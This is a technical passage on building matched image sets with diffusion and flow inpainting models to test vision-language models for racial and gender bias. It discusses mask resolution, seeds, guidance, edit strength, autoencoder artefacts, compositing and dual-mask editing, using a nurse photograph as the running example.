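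Suppose the nurse's ear is 40 pixels wide and 72 pixels tall. It fits in a box of 5 by 9 cells, and 24 of the 45 cells lie on the border of the box. The curved outline of the ear passes through many of these, so a single cell may hold both ear and hair. If the shrunken mask includes that cell, the generator can repaint up to seven pixels of hair beyond the ear. If the mask leaves it out, a strip of the original ear up to seven pixels wide can remain, which is more than a sixth of the ear's width. A soft mask can give the cell a value between 0 and 1, but this mixes the old and new content instead of separating them. The errors can reach slightly further than these figures suggest, because the decoder also uses neighbouring cells when it draws each block.

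Small corrections to a mask can therefore have no effect, or more effect than the researcher intended. Sirotkin and colleagues expand the mask by one pixel, an eighth of a cell's width. This may change nothing in the latent or add a whole row of cells, depending on where the outline falls and how the program resizes the mask. They edited images at 768 by 768 pixels, which gives only 96 by 96 cells at the same compression.

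Very narrow regions can fail to change. Avrahami and colleagues traced an edit that used a thin mask and the prompt "fire". Rough red colours appeared in the early steps, but the surrounding source latent then overwrote them. To prevent this, they started with a dilated mask and shrank it as the noise cleared, so that only the last steps used the thin one. This worked for white clouds and green smoke but had trouble with the details of a green bracelet. In the nurse photograph, a strip of wrist between a sleeve and a glove could cause the same difficulty. Another remedy is to crop the photograph around the part to be edited and enlarge the crop before editing. Doubling the ear's width and height gives it four times as many latent cells.

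### The straight path of a flow model

Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models are flow models. They also turn noise into an image under a prompt, but they mix the clean latent and the noise along a straight line. If $\sigma$ runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise, the path and its velocity are

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \frac{dz_\sigma}{d\sigma} = \epsilon - z_0.$$

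The network learns to predict the velocity instead of the noise. If it could predict the exact velocity for one particular image, the program could go from noise to that image in a single step. But many images could have led to the same noisy latent, and as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching*, explain, the learned velocity approximates an average over them. The average changes as the picture becomes clearer, so the program moves in short steps from each noise level $\sigma$ to a lower one $\sigma'$:

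$$z_{\sigma'} = z_\sigma + (\sigma' - \sigma)\, v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c).$$

The masked update is nearly the same in a flow model as in a diffusion model. The program keeps the generated latent inside the mask and uses $(1-\sigma)z^{\text{src}} + \sigma\epsilon$ outside it, which is the source latent at the matching point on its own straight path. Lu, Lian and colleagues (2025) show in *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* that this often leaves visible seams along the edge of the mask, as it does with diffusion models. Switching to a flow model does not by itself make the edit more local.

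Diffusion and flow models differ in what their settings mean. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a flow model gives image and noise a weight of 0.5 each. A diffusion model with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ gives each a weight of about 0.71, which is the same balance on a different scale. The models also spread their steps differently over the noise levels, so a step number or strength that worked well in one model may leave much more of the old face in another.

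### How the network gets information about the surroundings

*RePaint* and blended latent diffusion use a generator that was never trained on masks. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) points out that this allows a mask of any shape. But the network receives information about the surroundings only through the blended latent, and the results can match in texture while making no sense. In one example, the model filled a gap in a picture of a dog with matching fur where fur did not belong. The paper attributes this to the way the method adds noise to the source latent without regard to what it has generated so far. Every replacement brings back some of the mismatch, and later steps are too small to correct it.

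To deal with this, *RePaint* adds noise to the blended result, returns to an earlier step and denoises again. The results improved up to about ten repetitions, but the repetitions lengthened the running time. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, proved in a simplified linear setting that diffusion inpainting can handle new masks without retraining, but also that *RePaint* has a bias that interferes with recovering the true image. The formula printed in *RePaint* can also mislead implementers, because it gives the source the noise level of step $t$ when the generated part is already at $t-1$. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which uses the method to fill in dead regions of a particle detector, gives both parts the same noise level,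 as in the masked update above.

*RePaint* takes no prompt, so a researcher can't use it to request a particular group. Blended latent diffusion does take a prompt, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) uses it to change selected parts of images, including photographs of faces, so that the images show a different class.

Other generators are trained specifically for inpainting. Stable Diffusion inpainting has five extra input channels, according to its description on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Four hold the encoded photograph with the masked area removed, and one holds the mask. The developers trained the model normally for 595,000 steps and then on inpainting for another 440,000. FLUX.1 Fill [dev] is a more recent inpainting model, which its maker, Black Forest Labs, describes as a flow model with 12 billion parameters.

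*BrushNet* criticises the extra-channel design because the noisy latent, the mask and the photograph all meet in the first layer, where the text of the prompt can also influence how the network processes the photograph. In one test picture, the prompt mentioned a cat and a goldfish, and the goldfish was already visible outside the mask. The older methods drew a second fish. For this reason BrushNet, the model that Sirotkin and colleagues use, reads the photograph in a separate copy of the network with the text-processing layers removed. The features from this copy then go into the main network layer by layer:

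$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + w \cdot \mathcal{Z}(h_i^{\text{branch}}).$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $\mathcal{Z}$ is a small connecting layer that starts at zero, and $w$ controls how strongly the photograph constrains the result. The original generator stays unchanged, so users can attach the branch to different versions of it.

The scores below come from *BrushNet*'s own benchmark of 600 photographs and artworks. They are for fills inside an object's outline, before any original pixels are pasted back. Image Reward uses a model to predict which images people would prefer, and its scores are multiplied by ten here.

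| Model | Where the photograph enters | What needs training for inpainting | Image Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended latent diffusion | The latent, after every step | Nothing | 9.78 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | The first layer | The main network | 11.72 |
| BrushNet | Every layer, through a branch | The branch only | 12.36 |

All three models build on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the gap between the first two rows is good evidence that training on masks helps. BrushNet's lead is harder to interpret, because it trained on object outlines like those in the benchmark. *BrushNet* also reports a comparison meant to isolate the effect of the branch, but the scores for its single-network version are the averages for the existing Stable Diffusion inpainting model. The better design and the better-suited training data may both have contributed to BrushNet's lead.

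In *HarmonPaint*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) offer a different diagnosis of the same model. They looked at its attention maps, which show how much each part of the latent draws on every other part, and found that its early layers hardly distinguished the masked area from its surroundings. In their example, the model drew a rabbit with an incomplete body. Their fix reduces attention between the two areas. That may help with a new object, but a new face has to match the neck below it, so a researcher would want to check the lighting and the jawline before using this fix on people.

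### Flow methods that confine the edit to a region

Two methods from 2026 build the mask more deeply into a flow model. Xu, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *MaskFlow*, train the model on latents with less noise outside the mask than inside it. Inside, the latent follows the usual straight path. Outside, it follows

$$(1-\sigma^{\gamma})\,z^{\text{src}} + \sigma^{\gamma}\epsilon, \qquad \gamma = 1.5.$$

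When the masked area is half noise, the surroundings are only about 35% noise. The model therefore works from a clearer image of the ward while it is still forming the nurse's face. *MaskFlow* also blurs the edge of the mask and, at each step, adjusts the predicted image so that it blends gradually into the source.

Xu and colleagues used *MaskFlow* to fine-tune an editor called QwenImage-2511. On general scenes, its FID, the distance from a set of reference images, fell from 29.83 to 18.44. Fine-tuning on the same data without the new components lowered it to 21.46, so most of the improvement came from the extra training. The components may still matter for bias tests, because the researchers saw breaks in the texture around the edit when they left out the edge correction.

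Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-Flow*, avoid training altogether by using two prompts. For the nurse, the source prompt could be "a white nurse" and the target prompt "a Black nurse". The flow model predicts a velocity for each, and the program moves the latent along the difference:

$$\Delta v = v_\theta(z^{\text{tar}}_\sigma, \sigma, c^{\text{tar}}) - v_\theta(z^{\text{src}}_\sigma, \sigma, c^{\text{src}}).$$

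Both noisy latents contain the same random noise, so much of its effect cancels and the difference mostly reflects the change of prompt. After each step, the program keeps the result inside the editable region and pulls the rest back towards the source:

$$z = z^{\text{src}} + \rho\, W \odot (z^{\text{edit}} - z^{\text{src}}).$$

The weights $W$ are high in the region and low outside it, and $\rho$ limits how far the edit can move from the source.

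*SAM-Flow* makes a rough edit first, then finds the parts of the source and the rough edit that correspond to the words being changed, instead of taking the region from a segmentation mask. *ReFlex* (2025) also derives a mask from a word, such as "car" when a red car should become blue. Deriving the region from words is convenient for ordinary editing but risky for a matched set, since "Black" and "East Asian" could lead to different regions in the same photograph. A researcher could instead use one fixed mask for all versions. Cui and colleagues object to fixed masks because a new object may not have the same shape as the old one. New hair, for example, could well extend past the outline of the nurse's bun. A mask large enough for every version's hair would avoid both problems but would expose more of the background to editing.

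In its own tests, *SAM-Flow* balanced following the prompt and preserving the background better than earlier methods. However, those tests used *SAM-Flow*'s final mask to define the background, which favours *SAM-Flow* in the comparison.

### Seed and prompt

Inpainting starts from random noise, so the same photograph, mask and prompt can produce many different faces. A number called the seed determines the random draws. Sirotkin and colleagues gave every edit its own seed because they wanted a varied training set. In a bias test, different seeds alone can make the Black and white versions differ in smile, face shape or direction of gaze.

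With a shared seed, both versions start from the same noise. Diffusion models settle rough colours and shapes in the early steps and details later, as both Avrahami and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe, so a common start tends to give the two faces a similar layout. The benefit is easy to express for a single photograph. Suppose the model's score for each version varies between seeds with variance $s^2$, and the scores of two versions with the same seed have correlation $r$. The variance of the measured gap is then

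$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = 2s^2(1-r).$$

When the two images in a pair are generated from separate seeds, their random variation is uncorrelated ($r = 0$). If sharing a seed raises the correlation to 0.5, the variance of the difference between them falls by half, and averaging over ten seeds further divides it by ten. Neither sharing seeds nor averaging reduces a change that the generator makes for one group under every seed.

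Sharing a seed only works if the image size, number of steps and sampling method are also the same. Some methods draw new noise at every step, and the seed has to fix those draws too. Selecting the best fills can improve the results but undo the match. Avrahami and colleagues produced 24 fills per request and ranked them with CLIP. In a test with random masks and object names as prompts, an image classifier recognised the requested object in 28.66% of all fills and 54% of the top-ranked ones. But if a researcher picks the best Black nurse and the best white nurse separately, the two images will usually come from different seeds. It is better to pick one seed that gives a good result for every version.

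Choosing varied faces on purpose also distorts a plain average, because unusual faces get too much weight. Liu and colleagues developed a way to generate several fills that differ more than independent draws would, and tried it on FLUX.1 Fill. They correct the average by weighting each fill by $p/p'$, where $p$ is its probability density under normal sampling and $p'$ its density under the modified sampling. A researcher who picks a diverse set of faces by hand has no such weights, so the average describes those faces rather than the generator's usual output.

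The prompts should differ only in the word for the target attribute, as in Sirotkin and colleagues' "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man". This can be difficult, since "a photo of a Black woman" and "a photo of an Asian woman" also differ in the article. Small changes in wording can alter the picture, and Avrahami and colleagues got different pictures from "a beach!", "beaches" and "a day at the beach". It is safer to name the group in every prompt, including those for white people, so that the generator doesn't receive a more specific request for some groups than for others. A short prompt gives the generator fewer words to associate with a particular kind of face or clothing.

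### Guidance

Guidance determines how strongly the prompt affects the image. At each step, the program makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and then exaggerates the difference by a factor $g$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + g\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

With a guidance scale of $g = 1$, the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. *BrushNet* and *HarmonPaint* both use $g = 7.5$ with 50 steps, while *MaskFlow* uses $g = 4$. Classifier-free guidance requires a model that can also work without a prompt, which is why the developers of Stable Diffusion inpainting left out the text in 10% of the training examples.

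In a matched set, guidance that is too low can leave the person's group unclear, while guidance that is too high exaggerates whatever the generator associates with the word "Black" or "woman", including stereotyped details. The guidance value has to be the same for every version, and part of the test is worth repeating at another value. If the gap in the VLM's answers grows with the guidance, that gap may depend on how strongly the generator emphasizes each group's features.

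Some models have no empty-prompt prediction to adjust. According to Replicate's *flux-fill-dev* page, FLUX.1 Fill [dev] is "guidance-distilled" from FLUX.1 Fill [pro], meaning it learned to imitate the guided result in a single prediction. Lu and colleagues found that negative prompts, which describe what an image should not contain, had little effect on a related FLUX model. They tried prompts that should have lowered the image quality, but the images stayed sharp. They did not test facial expressions, but their result suggests that adding "smiling" as a negative prompt may not keep smiles out of the new faces.

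### How strongly to edit

Edit strength sets how much noise the program adds to the old face before it starts denoising. In a flow model that starts at $\sigma = 0.4$, the starting latent is 60% source and 40% noise. At $\sigma = 0.8$ only 20% comes from the source, and at $\sigma = 1$ nothing does. In blended latent diffusion, the starting step $k$ controls the amount of noise. *High-Resolution Image Editing via Multi-Stage Blended Diffusion* (2022) describes both extremes: SDEdit, an older method that starts from the input image, and *RePaint*, which starts from pure noise.

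Low strength preserves the nurse's pose and expression but also leaves traces of her original face. Skin tone may be especially persistent because the early steps decide the rough colours, and a low-strength edit skips those steps. The program may therefore redraw the nose and lips but leave the skin almost as light as before. The result can look like a white woman with a slight tan, so equal ratings for the original and the edit do not show that a VLM treats Black and white nurses equally.

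Full strength removes these traces of the original face, but it also loses the expression and the exact direction of the gaze. The neck and hairline still limit the head's pose, but nothing outside a face mask shows whether the person was smiling. An inpainting model with the face blanked out of its photograph input has the same trade-off, because the starting latent can still carry traces of the original face at any strength below the maximum.

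A sensible compromise is the lowest strength that reliably changes the target attribute, but that strength can differ between groups. A light-skinned woman may need a stronger edit to look Black than to look East Asian. If the researcher sets the strength separately for each group, the Black version will lose more of her original expression, which is a confound. It is safer to edit every version, including one that repaints her as white, at the strength the hardest change requires. Strength can also vary within a face. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes Differential Diffusion, which takes a map of how much each location may change. With this map, a researcher could edit the cheeks and nose strongly and the corners of the mouth less, although the lips would then keep more of their original shape and colour.

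### Editors that work from instructions

An instruction editor takes the whole photograph and a request such as "make this nurse a Black woman, and keep everything else the same". One example is FLUX.1 Kontext, which NVIDIA describes on its *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev* page as a tool for making targeted changes with text. Users can sometimes supply a mask as an extra image, but it only guides the edit. Xu and colleagues explain that these editors usually predict noise or velocity for the whole image without holding any region fixed, so they may also redraw the patient, the drip stand or the wall.

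Xu and colleagues compared edited images of general scenes with their sources using SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Outside the mask, the scores were 0.86 for Gemini 3, 0.79 for FLUX.2-dev, 0.74 for QwenImage-2511 and 0.61 for GPT Image 2. With *MaskFlow*, FLUX.2-dev and QwenImage-2511 both reached 0.9999. The benchmark's requests leave out which object to change and where it is, because the mask supplies that information. This puts instruction editors at a disadvantage that they would not have with a photograph of one nurse, so the scores probably overstate how much these editors would change outside the mask in a typical bias test.

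Bias researchers have reasons to use these editors anyway, as Jung and colleagues did when they changed the apparent sex of people in photographs. The editor receives the original face instead of a blank area, so it can keep the pose and expression that a full-strength inpainting edit loses. It can also change the nurse's face, neck and hands together, without separate masks or the mismatched skin that a face-only mask leaves. Even in a set of thousands, each photograph needs only a one-sentence instruction. The editors also make the requested change well. In the same benchmark, Gemini 3 and GPT Image 2 scored 0.97 for similarity to the intended result, against 0.98 for the best version of *MaskFlow*. If the editor has not moved the person, a researcher can still make a segmentation mask afterwards and copy the original pixels back around them.

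## Changes outside the mask

When a researcher inpaints only the face of a nurse in a photograph, the patient, the badge and the wall also change slightly, even though the mask excluded them. An out-of-mask change is any difference from the source image in pixels that the edit should have left unchanged. These changes distort a bias test if they affect the model's answer and differ between the versions in a matched set.

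### Why the decoder redraws everything

During inpainting, the program keeps the latent for the area outside the mask unchanged, but the vision-language model receives pixels. The decoder generates all of these pixels, inside and outside the mask, from the much smaller latent, so it has to make up the missing detail.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain which detail goes missing. They treat a photograph $x$ as the sum of a scene and random noise from the camera's sensor. The latent $z$ has room for the scene but very little for the noise. If the autoencoder trains to minimise squared error, its best output is the average of all the photographs that would give the same latent, written $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$. The variation among photographs splits into two parts:

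$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]) + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid z)].$$

Decoding preserves the first part, but the averaging removes the second, which includes most of the sensor noise. Sensor noise is mostly fine grain, so the decoded photograph is smoother than the original. This derivation is approximate because actual autoencoders also train on goals other than squared error. But in Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1, images with more fine texture had larger reconstruction errors, with a correlation of about 0.94.

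The autoencoder tends to make larger errors in small regions that show rare objects, according to *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026), so it may distort the lettering on the nurse's badge more than the wall. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found shifts in colour and brightness, which grew each time they encoded and decoded the same image. A researcher who edits the nurse's face and hands in separate passes therefore alters the ward twice. If only the Black version needs the second pass, its background will differ from the white version's.

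The new face can also affect how the decoder draws its surroundings. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, calculated that one cell of FLUX's latent can influence an area 536 pixels wide, not counting a layer that connects the whole image. But when they changed single cells in images 256 pixels wide, half of the effect fell within about 16 pixels and 90% within 105. They also found that blending two latents under a shrunken mask can cause halos at the edge and discoloration far from it. Since these changes depend on what the generator painted, they can differ between a Black and a white version even with identical settings.

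### How much the unedited pixels change

To measure the shift, Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 triplets. Each contains a real photograph, an inpainted version, and that inpainted version with the original pixels restored outside the mask. The photographs came from four collections of faces, streets, indoor scenes and general subjects, and three diffusion models did the inpainting. Most edits were small, with about half the masks covering less than 5% of the image. Even so, 43% of the total change in pixel values lay outside the masks.

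To separate the effects of the autoencoder and the generator, the researchers then encoded and decoded the photographs without editing them and compared the background texture with that of the originals. This step produced 97.3% of the background shift found in fully inpainted images. Running the generator with the background latent held fixed added 1.6%. The shift is therefore almost entirely caused by compression, at least in these models. A measure of texture across the background could still miss a small local change, such as a different colour on the edge of a collar, so the result does not rule out leakage from the new face.

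Restoring the original pixels made the images much more similar to their sources, as measured by SSIM.

| Collection | Main subject | Similarity after inpainting | After restoring pixels outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Faces | 0.781 | 0.911 |
| CityScapes | Streets | 0.811 | 0.918 |
| OpenImages | General | 0.739 | 0.880 |
| SUN-RGBD | Indoor scenes | 0.851 | 0.950 |

The scores include the repainted area, so they stay below 1 even when everything outside it is identical. On CelebA-HQ, restoring the original pixels outside the mask removed more than half of the difference between the score and 1.

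A bias researcher may care more about changes to faces outside the mask, such as the patient's. For CelebA-HQ edits that did not target the face, Nebioglu and colleagues compared the face before and after with ArcFace, a face recognition network. The similarity was 0.912, against 1.000 for an unchanged face. In a study, 153 participants correctly identified 70.6% of these images as edited, but only 55.1% after the original pixels outside the mask were restored. For indoor scenes without faces, restoring the pixels made almost no difference to their accuracy.

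Newer generators still change the background, but less than older ones. The study's measure of leftover background change was 2.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.18 for SDXL and 1.63 for FLUX.1 Fill, whose latent holds 16 numbers per cell instead of four. It was zero for *RePaint*, which works directly on pixels but took about nine minutes for one small image.

### Whether a VLM reacts to the shift

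The study was mainly about software that detects AI-generated images, which can react strongly to the autoencoder. One detector, Corvi2023, flagged untouched photographs as fake at a rate of 0.01. The rate rose to 0.91 after the researchers encoded and decoded real photographs without editing them. For inpainted images, putting the real content back inside the mask lowered the rate only from 0.89 to 0.88.

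This does not show that a VLM would rate a nurse differently after the same treatment. Developers train detectors to find this kind of trace, while a VLM learns to describe what is in the picture. Another detector in the study, UnivFD, uses CLIP's image features and was right only 55.2% of the time on real and inpainted images, barely better than guessing. That could mean CLIP's features contain little of the trace, or that UnivFD learned to detect something else.

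There is better evidence that models like CLIP register other kinds of image processing. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 networks that turn images into features. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these features how an image had been processed. With CLIP-type networks, the classifiers could identify which of six levels of JPEG compression or three levels of sharpening an image had with over 80% accuracy. Many of the differences were too subtle for people to see.

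They then checked whether the traces affected object recognition. They classified each test image using the labels of the most similar labelled images. Accuracy could change a lot when images with the correct label had one level of compression and those with wrong labels had another, but it usually fell only slightly when they assigned the levels at random. A processing trace is therefore most likely to distort a bias test when it coincides with the target attribute, as it does if the researcher edits only the Black versions.

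*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports similar evidence from image search, where models ranked AI-generated images above real ones even though the generated images did not match the query better. A test that ranks photographs for "a photo of a doctor" could therefore favour whichever group has more generated images. But the generated images in that study were entirely synthetic, and Ramos and colleagues did not test autoencoder traces or judgements about people. We cannot tell from these results how much the shift would change a VLM's rating of the nurse, so it is sensible to design the test to minimise the shift's effect.

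### Editing one version or all of them

Keeping the original photograph of the white nurse and generating only a Black version halves the computation and leaves one version free of editing errors. But editing then affects the images of only one group.

Let $a_W$ and $a_B$ be the scores a VLM would give the white and Black nurses if editing had no side effects. Suppose that editing changes the score by a shared amount $e$ plus an amount $d_W$ or $d_B$ that depends on the group. If the researcher compares the untouched photograph with the edited one, the measured gap is

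$$(a_B - a_W) + e + d_B.$$

If both versions go through the same pipeline, it is

$$(a_B - a_W) + (d_B - d_W).$$

For example, suppose the model treats the two nurses equally, but the edit lowers the score by 3 points for a white face and 4 points for a Black one. The first design shows a false gap of 4 points and the second a false gap of 1. The white version therefore needs a same-group edit, which repaints the nurse as white using the same mask and settings. Lui and colleagues did this in their test of occupations.

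*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows how mixing real and generated images unevenly in training data can mislead a model. It discusses a collection with many smiling men but few smiling women. If a developer balances the collection by adding generated pictures of smiling women, a model could learn that generated women smile and real women do not, relying on traces of the generator rather than the mouth. The paper proves that, if real and generated images are distinguishable and the original collection is skewed in this way, no choice of added images can make the label independent of the group and the image's source taken together.

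*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs, again for training. One dataset combined original COCO photographs with inpainted versions showing the other gender. The second used only inpainted people. The researchers trained image classifiers on each, then covered the people in real test photographs to see whether the classifiers still favoured one gender. For the ResNet-50 network, the imbalance was 6.3 to 1 after training on the originals, 4.6 to 1 with the mixed dataset, and 1.1 to 1 with the fully inpainted one. Object recognition accuracy was nearly the same. A VLM doesn't learn from the images in a bias test, so the size of this improvement may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a model can pick up the difference between real and inpainted people when it coincides with gender.

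Using one pipeline leaves the group-dependent part, $d_B - d_W$, and there is reason to expect that it isn't always zero. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) compressed faces from four racial groups with nine neural networks built for image compression. At strong compression, African faces came out lighter, while the other groups' skin changed less. When people labelled skin type in a sample of the images, their accuracy on African faces dropped by 32% after the strongest compression. Standard measures of image error, including SSIM, were almost identical for all groups, so they couldn't be used to detect the problem.

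Blur alone also affected the groups differently. After blurring, a classifier assigned more than 30% of African faces to skin types uncommon in their group, compared with at most 6% of faces in the other groups. A VLM could have a similar weakness, so the same loss of texture could change its answers more for one group.

These experiments used faces only 64 pixels wide and far stronger compression than an image editor applies. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) also compressed faces heavily, to 512 or 1,024 bytes. Face recognition errors stayed low overall, but the gaps between groups widened, sharply with JPEG 2000. Some skin-tone groups had as few as four people, so their estimates are rough. Neither study gives a usable estimate for an inpainting autoencoder, but both show that a researcher can't assume the same process affects everyone equally, or check this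 with an overall similarity score alone.

### Putting the original pixels back

Compositing removes the autoencoder shift outside the mask. After decoding, the program keeps the edited pixels inside the mask and takes all the others from the source:

$$x^{\text{final}} = m \odot x^{\text{edit}} + (1-m) \odot x^{\text{source}}.$$

This looks like the blending step used during inpainting, but here $x$ stands for pixels and $m$ is the mask at full resolution. The result doesn't go through the decoder, so the background is identical in every version and the parts of $B$ outside the mask can't vary with $G$.

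Several common tools already support compositing, which pastes the edited region back into the original image. Nebioglu and colleagues list the "Only masked" setting in Automatic1111, Photoshop's Generative Fill, and an option in the diffusers library that is off by default. Two researchers who use the same inpainting model may therefore get different backgrounds, so a description of a bias test should state whether it used compositing. Readers who have the image pairs can easily check this by measuring the pixel differences outside the mask.

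The way the program saves the images can undo part of the benefit. Photographs are often JPEG files, while generators often save images without loss, so the two versions in a pair can have different compression histories. Nebioglu and colleagues avoided this by saving every image the same way. A lossless format is simplest for a composited set, because saving as JPEG can again change pixels just outside the mask.

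An edited photograph still differs from an untouched one after compositing, because the new face comes from the decoder. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Order within Chaos* that generated areas are unnaturally smooth, because both the generator and the decoder suppress fine variation, and that an abrupt change appears at the boundary. Compositing therefore leaves a smooth face in a grainy photograph, and the researcher still needs to edit every version so that they all have the same mismatch.

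Sometimes the mismatch is visible as a seam. The authors of *Aligned Stable Inpainting* found differences in brightness, saturation and hue along the mask's edge with both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1 Fill. Without compositing, a colour shift that affects the whole picture is hard to see, but pasting original pixels next to shifted ones exposes it. They define a score for seams,

$$CI_r = \frac{1}{|B_r|}\sum_{i \in B_r} \left\lVert \nabla L(\hat x)_i - \nabla L(x)_i \right\rVert_1,$$

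where $B_r$ is a band of pixels around the mask's edge, $L$ blurs the image to leave only broad areas of colour, and $\nabla$ measures how quickly the colour changes from one pixel to the next. The score compares the edited image $\hat x$ with the source $x$. In a bias test, it would also rise when the new skin is darker than the old, as the researcher intended. Comparing the average scores of Black and white versions would therefore confuse a bad seam with a successful edit.

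The usual ways of hiding seams can change the target attribute. Feathering mixes old and new pixels in a narrow band, so a Black face on a white nurse's neck would have a rim of intermediate skin colour. Poisson blending, which Nebioglu and colleagues suggest for seams, keeps the fine detail of the new area but adjusts its colours to match the surrounding pixels. If those pixels are light skin, it can lighten the entire face. This would affect the Black version much more than the white one. If the mask includes the neck and its edge follows the hairline and collar, the blending has less light skin to match.

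Other researchers change the decoding or blending step instead. *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) retrains the autoencoder on partly masked images to prevent colour breaks. Bradbury and Zhong combine the latents with a small extra network, which reduces errors around edges by up to 53%. Wang and colleagues train a decoder to match the colours of the new area to the visible pixels, and test it on landscapes, buildings and interiors. Before using such a decoder on people, a researcher should check that it doesn't shift dark skin towards the colour of its surroundings.

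### When the surroundings should change

A perfectly preserved background can also be wrong. Suppose a mirror above the ward's sink shows the nurse's face. If the edit changes her from a white woman to a Black woman, the mirror will still show a white woman after compositing. If a whole-person edit replaces her with a short-haired man, the shadow on the wall may still have a bun. Skin and clothes also reflect some coloured light onto nearby surfaces, so the pillow beside her might need a slightly different tint.

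Editing every version does not cancel these errors, because the white version still matches the white face in the mirror and the Black version does not. A VLM may then detect two people in the picture, or process the image differently because it is odd, and the resulting gap would look like racial bias.

The leftover cues can also interfere with the inpainting itself. Wang and colleagues explain in *Aligned Stable Inpainting* that a shadow or a similar object outside the mask can lead the generator to recreate what the mask removed. For example, a bun's shadow could lead it to draw the bun again in a version that should have short hair.

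The size of the problem depends on what the mask covers. Changing only a face usually has little effect on the light in the room, so it is reasonable to composite everything else from the original photograph. Editing a whole person can change their outline and the colour of their clothes, which makes shadows matter more. The researcher can add the reflection or shadow to the mask, or leave out photographs with mirrors and strong shadows. Leaving them out is safer but makes the test less varied.

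### Separate masks for what must change and what must stay

An ordinary mask divides the picture into two parts, so the researcher must either leave a shadow unchanged or include it in the edit. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this choice by using two masks when they edited chest X-rays to test medical image models. An edit mask marks what must change, a keep mask marks what must not, and the generator may adjust anything outside both to keep the picture consistent.

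*RadEdit* first adds noise to the source and records the random terms needed to recover it. Reusing them later helps to preserve the original structure. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with strong guidance from the prompt, $\epsilon^{\text{guided}}$, and one without a prompt, $\epsilon^{\varnothing}$. The program combines them as

$$\hat\epsilon = m_{\text{edit}} \odot \epsilon^{\text{guided}} + (1-m_{\text{edit}}) \odot \epsilon^{\varnothing},$$

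so the prompt directly affects only the edit area. After using this prediction to get a less noisy latent, the program restores the source latent in the keep area, as ordinary inpainting does outside its mask. If the masks overlap, the keep mask wins because the program applies it last.

In the ward, the edit mask could cover the nurse, and the keep mask could cover the patient, the drip stand and the bed. The wall and floor would be free to change, so her shadow could adapt to a new outline. Her reflection would need to be in the edit mask, since the free area receives no prompt asking for a Black woman. Each version would also get a slightly different wall, which is a new change outside the mask, so the free area should be only as large as the shadows require. *RadEdit* works on latents, so even the keep area passes through the decoder, and a researcher who needs that area to be identical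 has to restore its original pixels afterwards.

The X-ray experiments show why the second mask can be necessary. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain. Because the two appear together so often, an editor working from a prompt alone tended to remove the drain along with the pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues put the drain in the keep mask and produced 628 images with a drain but no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

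They also removed signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays. One classifier's training data took all its positive images from one source and all its negative images from another, so the classifier could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. For both tasks, they compared a weak classifier like this with a stronger one trained on more suitable data.

| Condition | Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
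|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Weak | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Strong | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Weak | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Strong | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The weak COVID-19 classifier still classified almost all of the edited images as positive, which suggests that it was relying on features such as the markings that hospitals add to X-rays. The strong classifiers serve as a control for editing errors. If flaws in the edited images had caused the failures, the strong classifiers should have struggled too. The COVID-19 result is convincing evidence against that explanation. However, the strong pneumothorax classifier lost 12 points. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this drop to some remaining reliance on drains, but editing flaws could explain part of it.

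Another experiment tested whether the outlines of healthy lungs stayed in place when edits added fluid to them. A separate model traced the lungs, and its overlap with the correct outlines was 95.5 out of 100 on the original images. The score fell to 80.1 after edits guided only by a prompt, but only to 93.9 with *RadEdit*, which also uses masks. Both kinds of edit used the same method of recovering the source, so the masks prevented most of the unwanted movement.

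The control is harder to copy in a test for social bias. A medical researcher can train a classifier on data where drains and disease coincide less often, and can check its output against a correct diagnosis. No VLM is known to treat every group equally, and there is no correct competence rating for the nurse. If every VLM in a test rates the Black version lower, the cause may be a bias the models share or a flaw in the edited images.

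## Unrequested changes inside the mask

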